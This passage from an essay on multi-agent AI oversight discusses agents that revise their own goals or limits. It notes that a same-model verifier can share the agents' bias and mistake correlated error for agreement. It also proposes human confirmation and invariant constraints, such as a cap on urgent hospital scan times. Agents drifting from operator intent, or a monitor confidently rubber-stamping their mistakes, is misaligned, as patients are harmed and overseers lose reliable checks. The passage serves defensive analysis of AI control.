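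This risk arises because Wang and colleagues changed Ashby's design to let the slow loop move the limits, which the homeostat could not do. They require evidence and explicit confirmation before a research agent adopts a revised question. For a group of agents, it would be safer if that confirmation had to come from a person who had seen the results of a disturbance test.

A verifier built on the same model as the other agents might not help. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that similar agents with a shared weakness can all confidently make the same mistake, which looks like agreement to a monitor. If the verifier is also biased toward busy machines, it may accept 65% as a sensible reading of the instruction. A load meter doesn't have this bias, but many goals are harder to measure than load.

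An observer also can't, in general, work out a unique goal from an agent's behaviour alone, as Jørgensen and colleagues note.

The operator could instead set limits on the outcomes that matter, without first identifying what the group is defending. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, uses the term "invariant goals" for constraints that an agent must always respect, such as a cap on the resources it uses. For the hospital, the constraint might be that no urgent scan takes longer than ten minutes. This constraint would catch the harm whatever its origin, but only if someone measured scan times, since a chart of the pool's load would not show the delays.
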